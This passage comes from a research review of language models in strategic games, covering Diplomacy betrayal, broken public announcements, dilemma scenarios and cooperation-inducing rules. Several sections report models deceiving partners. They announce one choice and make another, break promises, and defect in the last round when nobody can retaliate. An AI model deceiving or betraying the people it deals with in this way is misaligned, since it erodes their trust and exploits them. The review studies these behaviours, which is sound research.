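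The results on alliances are weak. Knowing to look for words such as "alliance" and "cooperation" improved accuracy in dating the extracts by 35 percentage points, but with so few extracts this could be chance (p = 0.071). The proposal closest to betrayal, that the model offered pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers, gave no reliable improvement (p = 0.653). Looking for talk of dividing the map into "your area" and "my area" did help, as did looking for a habit of posing as Napoleon.

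This is not evidence that training left betrayal unchanged. A betrayal involves a promise and a later attack, and an extract of only 250 tokens might not include both. A better test would apply Duffy and colleagues' promise-tracking method to games from the start and end of training.

The small reward for sending messages also taught the model to send the same message repeatedly. It then began to duplicate entries in its private diary, even though those earned no reward. An increase in friendly messages during such training might therefore result only from the reward for sending messages.

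### Whether a winner has to betray anyone

To win standard Diplomacy, a player must take centres from other players, but not necessarily from an ally. If two allies conquer everyone else, one can finish with 18 centres and the other with 16 without either entering the other's territory. The second player has lost and may well feel cheated, but the winner has broken a promise only if the two had agreed to share a draw or stay level. In *Cooperate to Compete*, two players who need different regions can help each other until one of them finishes. In So Long Sucker, the winner has to outlast every ally, but two players could still agree openly that their alliance ends once the others are out.

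A rule can also make lying necessary without giving partners any reason to betray each other. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a hidden evil team tries to kill the good players before they can execute its leader. The evil players have to deceive the good ones but win or lose as a team.

The results fit the view that betrayal is common in games with one winner and sometimes profitable, but not necessary to win. Cicero rarely broke its commitments. Gemini 3.1 Pro won as often as people did while keeping more of its agreements. In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke about a third of its promises and scored 39.5, while Kimi-K2 broke half and scored 40.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Mistral-Small broke nearly half and scored only 31.1. Weak models improved most when they stopped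 ordering their units to hold. When the researchers forcefully told Devstral-Small to attack, it won nine out of ten games as France instead of three.

None of these studies can show how much of the betrayal comes from the win rule, because none had the same models play under a different scoring rule. The prompts make this even harder to judge, since a model told that it must reach 18 centres, or that it should expand aggressively, may be following the instruction more than the incentive. GPT-4 had no such instruction in 2023 and fought little even under the win rule.

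The promise-tracking method would work just as well on Welfare Diplomacy, with neutral prompts for both games. If models broke as many promises of support there as in standard Diplomacy, the cause would probably be poor order-writing. If they broke far fewer non-aggression pacts with neighbours they could easily attack, the difference would be due to the scoring rule.

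## Experiments that vary the payoffs in small games

Testing a scoring rule in Diplomacy is expensive, and Mukobi and colleagues could afford only five games for most conditions. Small games have a handful of actions and payoffs that fit into a few lines, so researchers can give the same model many different payoffs and repeat each test thousands of times. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 51,906 trials with 25 language models for $1,950.

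Small games can show how payoffs affect free-riding and broken promises, but they reveal much less about alliances. They have no map, so no player has more dangerous neighbours than another, and no armies, so nobody has to give up their defences to cooperate. In most of them, players also can't target individuals, so two players can't gang up on a third, and a player who wants to punish one member of a group has to hurt everybody.

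### Announcing one thing and doing another

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first writes a private plan. The agents then announce their intended actions in turn, and each can see the announcements made before its own. Finally, all the agents choose their actions in private. The announcements have no direct effect on payoffs and are not binding. After the round, the agents see what everyone did and earned, and rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings go into the next round's prompt.

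The table shows how often agents did not do what they had announced in games where one model filled all five seats. Each percentage is based on 1,000 decisions.

| Game | Payoff to each player | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Value of own dish, minus a fifth of the bill | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol bar | 0 for staying home; 10 for going if at most two go, −5 if more do | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
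| Tragedy of the commons | Own catch of 0–5 fish, or nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public goods | Tokens kept out of 5, plus a fifth of 1.5 times the common pool | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest link | 3 × the group's lowest effort, minus 2 × own effort (0–5) | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

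Shi and colleagues write that the same model ranges from 0% to 98.6%, but the 0% comes from Claude and the 98.6% from Llama. Llama has the widest range of any single model, from 10.1% to 98.6%.

In the weakest-link game, a player gains nothing by breaking an announcement. If all five players give an effort of 5, each gets 15 − 10 = 5 points. A player who announces 5 but gives 4 gets 12 − 8 = 4, and the others drop to 12 − 10 = 2. A false announcement can't help either, because promising too much makes the others waste effort and promising too little may persuade them to give less. Claude's agents always gave 5 and never broke an announcement. GPT-5.2's agents broke 57% of theirs in the first round and 11% in the last. They still averaged only 0.62 points, probably because they had settled on low effort and announced it truthfully.

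In the diner's dilemma, five friends split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the person who eats it and costs 2, while an expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8.

| Orders | Each cheap diner gets | Each expensive diner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Five cheap | 3 | – |
| Four cheap, one expensive | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| One cheap, four expensive | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| Five expensive | – | 2 |

Whatever the others do, a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.8 and costs the other four a total of 4.8. A diner would order the cheap dish only if they valued the others' money at least 79% as much as their own. A false announcement could be useful, because the liar saves 1.2 for each person it persuades to order cheaply.

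GPT-5.2's agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one at least 90% of the time in every round. They always earned exactly 2 and gave one another an average trust rating of 1.17, so the lies fooled nobody. Claude's agents all lied in the first round too, but only 6% lied in the second, when they kept ordering the expensive dish but began to announce it. Under the same payoffs, both models made the selfish choice but differed in how honest they were about it.

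Llama's agents did the reverse, announcing the expensive dish, ordering the cheap one and earning 2.99 each. They broke 98.4% of their announcements, the highest rate in the game, yet nobody lost anything by it. In the El Farol bar, they nearly always earned nothing, which means they announced they were going and then stayed at home. The rate of broken announcements is therefore a poor measure of betrayal unless one also checks who gained and who lost.

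In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama had already planned almost all of these deviations privately. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements it later broke. The prompts may have encouraged such planning, because many people would take them as a hint that lying was part of the game. They ask separately what the agent will do and what it will say, and later ask for its "ACTUAL" action and stress that this choice is private.

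Llama's generosity lowered its payoffs when it played with other models. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first averaged 0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02, and they averaged 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last. Shi and colleagues think Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as talk. This explanation doesn't fit one of their results, in which two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 4.38 each, well ahead of the others. When one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, or the reverse, the agents soon announced their expensive orders truthfully, but they didn't become more cooperative and earned about 2 each.

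### The same dangers told as different games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models realistic stories instead of bare payoffs. The stories draw on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of these risks as involving a strategic choice by several parties, and matched each to an average of three types of two-player game that could describe it. It then wrote a story for every match and graded the results, which left 1,535 scenarios.

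In one scenario, two rival states must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Each does best if it speeds up while the other holds back, and worst if the roles are reversed, but both prefer mutual limits to an arms race. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. If an arms race were worse for both sides than falling behind, the game would be chicken.

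The table shows how often two copies of the same model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. The averages cover 15 models.

| Game | What makes it hard | Average (%) | Lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 47 | 2 | 98 |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to back down, but disaster follows if neither does | 77 | 36 | 92 |
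| Battle of the sexes | Both want to make the same choice but prefer different ones | 47 | 23 | 68 |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation is best for both but risky if the other holds back | 57 | 20 | 85 |
| Coordination | Both only have to make the same choice | 80 | 50 | 92 |
| No conflict | Nothing; this is a check | 100 | 96 | 100 |

Overall, models reached the best outcome in 61% of scenarios. Not all of the failures came from selfish choices. In the battle of the sexes, models matched each other's choice 47% of the time on average, which is no better than the 50% expected from two players tossing coins.

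The most useful comparison is between the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, because the main difference is that mutual defection is disastrous in chicken. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 8% in the prisoner's dilemma to 87% in chicken, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 9% to 79%, while Claude Opus 4.5's changed little, from 98% to 92%. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, since in many chicken scenarios the total payoff is just as high if only one side backs down. Even so, DeepSeek's cooperation seems to depend heavily on the payoffs, and Claude's very little.

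Scores were six points lower on average when different models played each other, and most of that loss fell on the most cooperative models. Copies of one model have an advantage in these games because they tend to reason alike, which helps them make matching choices without talking.

The wording affected models' choices about as much as the game did. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, leaving the incentives unchanged, the share of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. This adds to the doubts about Welfare Diplomacy, where the prompt describes points as an investment in citizens' welfare. If a story can make models much more cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma, that description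 may well have affected how willing GPT-4 was to attack.

### Developers and generations

Affonso tested models on 38 games, ten of which measure cooperation. Four of the ten are prisoner's dilemmas in which a lone defector gets 4, 5, 6 or 7 points, depending on the game. Varying this payoff could show how sensitive a model is to temptation, but the paper's tables pool the results of all ten games. In most games, players knew they had ten rounds. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated.

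| Model | All rounds (%) | After the partner cooperated (%) | After the partner defected (%) | Tenth round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The models differed far less in games that call only for coordination, where their success rates ranged from 62% to 85%.

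Affonso concludes that a model's developer is the best predictor of how much the model cooperates. The four larger Anthropic models are close together, between 69% and 72%, but OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Knowing that a model comes from OpenAI or Google therefore gives little indication of how much it cooperates.

The comparison across developers is also uneven. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as one that copies its partner's last move, and played each game once against each strategy. The 16 smaller models also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the rounds before its moves, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku had faced the same mix of partners' moves as Opus, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%.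 This would close almost half the gap between their cooperation rates, although Opus's partners cooperated partly because Opus did. GPT-5 Nano's low score needs no such adjustment, since the model defected whatever its partner did.

Comparisons between generations of small models are fairer, because those models played with the same kinds of partners. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for version 2.5 and 56.8% for version 3. The larger models show no steady trend. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7%, was well below Gemini 3 Pro. Changing the version can therefore raise or lower cooperation as much as changing the developer.

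Two of these findings are relevant to Welfare Diplomacy. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and never in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate. A player like that would be dangerous in the last years of a disarmament pact if attacking earned it points. The more cooperative models also stopped cooperating when a partner defected, unlike GPT-4 in 2023, which kept disarming next to an invader. However, retaliating in a prisoner's dilemma raises a player's immediate payoff, while in Welfare Diplomacy it means giving up points.

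### Rules that restore cooperation

Testing whether a rule prevents defection requires players who would defect without it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. In one-shot games with no additional rules, five of the six models defected nearly every time, while the oldest, GPT-4o, often cooperated.

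Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that make cooperation rational. In their prisoner's dilemma, which has the same payoffs as the earlier one, mutual cooperation earns each player 2, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector 3 to its partner's 0. The additional rules work as follows:

- **Repetition.** After each round, the same players have an 80% chance of playing another, so they play five on average. Two cooperators can expect 10 points each. A player who defects from the start against a partner who never forgives can expect only 3 + 4 = 7.
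- **Reputation.** Players meet a new partner each round and see how that partner has played before. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the people whom the partner met.
- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator choose for them. If it cooperates when both delegate and defects for anyone who delegates alone, a player never loses by delegating.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a lone defector has to pay the other player 2 points, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other does.

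For mediation and contracts, each model proposed terms and the players voted on them. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Added rule | All models equally common (%) | After selection for higher payoffs (%) |
|---|---|---|
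| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32 | – |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every one of these rules except the simpler form of reputation, for which they have a weaker result. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't explain why contracts worked more than three times as well as the fuller form of reputation. Part of the reason may be that reputation requires players to infer more about strangers. With reputation, models often mentioned uncertainty about the other player, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

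This is the clearest evidence in the small-game studies that rules can change behaviour. The models and their instructions stayed the same, yet the average rose from 7% to as much as 80%, and the models mostly gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. But the results also depended on the model. With a mediator, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 87% and GPT-4o only 24%, partly because GPT-4o sometimes identified the best choice and then picked at random to stay unpredictable.

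The same remedy can also fail in a different game. Cobben and colleagues added descriptions of similar arrangements to their scenarios for six models. A mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, but contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, a player who hears that the other side will back down has a good reason not to back down. The share of games in which neither side did so rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

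Diplomacy has no enforceable contracts and no mediator who can move units, so players have to rely on something more like repetition and reputation. These remedies were weaker than contracts and mediation when all the models Tewolde and colleagues tested were equally common. Repetition became almost fully effective in a simulation of selection among the models, but they could not run that simulation for reputation.

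### Training on one's own payoff or on everyone's

Piche and colleagues found that training models, rather than selecting among existing ones, may have the opposite effect. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for their own payoffs in three repeated two-player games. All the models ended up greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out fairly cooperative and drifted towards defection.

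This seems to contradict the 99% that Tewolde and colleagues' simulation reached with repetition. Most likely, their population already contained models that reward cooperation and punish defection, so defectors earned less. By contrast, a learner whose partner doesn't yet retaliate gains by defecting, and since the partner is learning to defect too, neither learns to reciprocate. The fixed number of rounds is not the cause, because Piche and colleagues saw no difference when the ending was random.

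In the game where players have to ask each other who values the coins more, greedy agents answered truthfully and then claimed all the coins anyway.

The most direct alternative is to put the other player's payoff into the reward, as Piche and colleagues did for the welfare-maximisers that selfish players exploited so easily. That reward always values both players' points equally. Advantage Alignment, the method that trained the reciprocators, instead varies the weight on the other player's payoff. If *Aₜ* measures how much better than expected an action in round *t* turned out for the agent, and *Bₜ* how much better it turned out for the partner, training strengthens or weakens the action roughly in proportion to

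*Aₜ* + *b* × (sum of the agent's earlier *A*s) × *Bₜ*

where *b* is a positive constant and recent rounds count more. Suppose *b* is 0.5. If the earlier rounds add up to +2, the partner's result has a weight of +1, as it does for an agent trained on the sum of payoffs. If they add up to −2, the weight is −1, and the agent learns to do what hurts the partner, much as Kramár and colleagues' sanctioning agents do to someone who has broken an agreement. During training, the method therefore needs to know the partner's results. The finished agent doesn't.

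The trained agents mostly resisted exploitation. In a game of dividing hats, books and balls without talking, two of them averaged 109.8 points each, about 86% of the maximum. Against a player who always claimed everything, a trained agent got 82.0 points and its opponent got 86.5, whereas an unconditional cooperator got 68.3 and its opponent got 141.7. But the trained agents were not especially kind to an unconditional cooperator, taking 134 points and leaving it 102.7. Without the additional term in the formula, every run produced greedy agents.

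The method is also fragile. In the hats game, agents turned greedy if they trained only against the latest version of themselves instead of a mixture of old and new versions. When the researchers tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce garbled text. A language model can therefore learn reciprocity from payoffs, but designers cannot yet rely on it to do so.

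### The game, the model and the match between them

The 18 percentages in Shi and colleagues' table allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in broken announcements comes from the game and how much from the model. In a standard analysis of variance, 35% of the variation comes from some games having higher rates across all models, and 16% from some models having higher rates across all games. The remaining 49% comes from particular combinations of game and model. For example, Llama followed its announcements in the fishing game but not in the public goods game, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse.

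The same calculation for Cobben and colleagues' 15 models, excluding the games without conflict, gives 33% for the game, 27% for the model and 40% for the combination. The split is similar, although it concerns how often players reached the best joint outcome rather than betrayal.

Neither estimate is precise. The first is based on only three models and includes Llama's harmless false announcements along with the selfish ones. In both studies, the games differ in their stories as well as their payoffs, so some of the apparent effect of the payoffs may come from the wording. The shares would change with different games or models.

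Still, the large share for combinations makes it risky to generalise from one model. Testing only DeepSeek V3.2 would suggest that payoffs decide nearly everything, while testing only Claude Opus 4.5 would suggest that they hardly matter. GPT-4's peaceful games of Welfare Diplomacy are likewise weak evidence of how another model would respond to the same rule.
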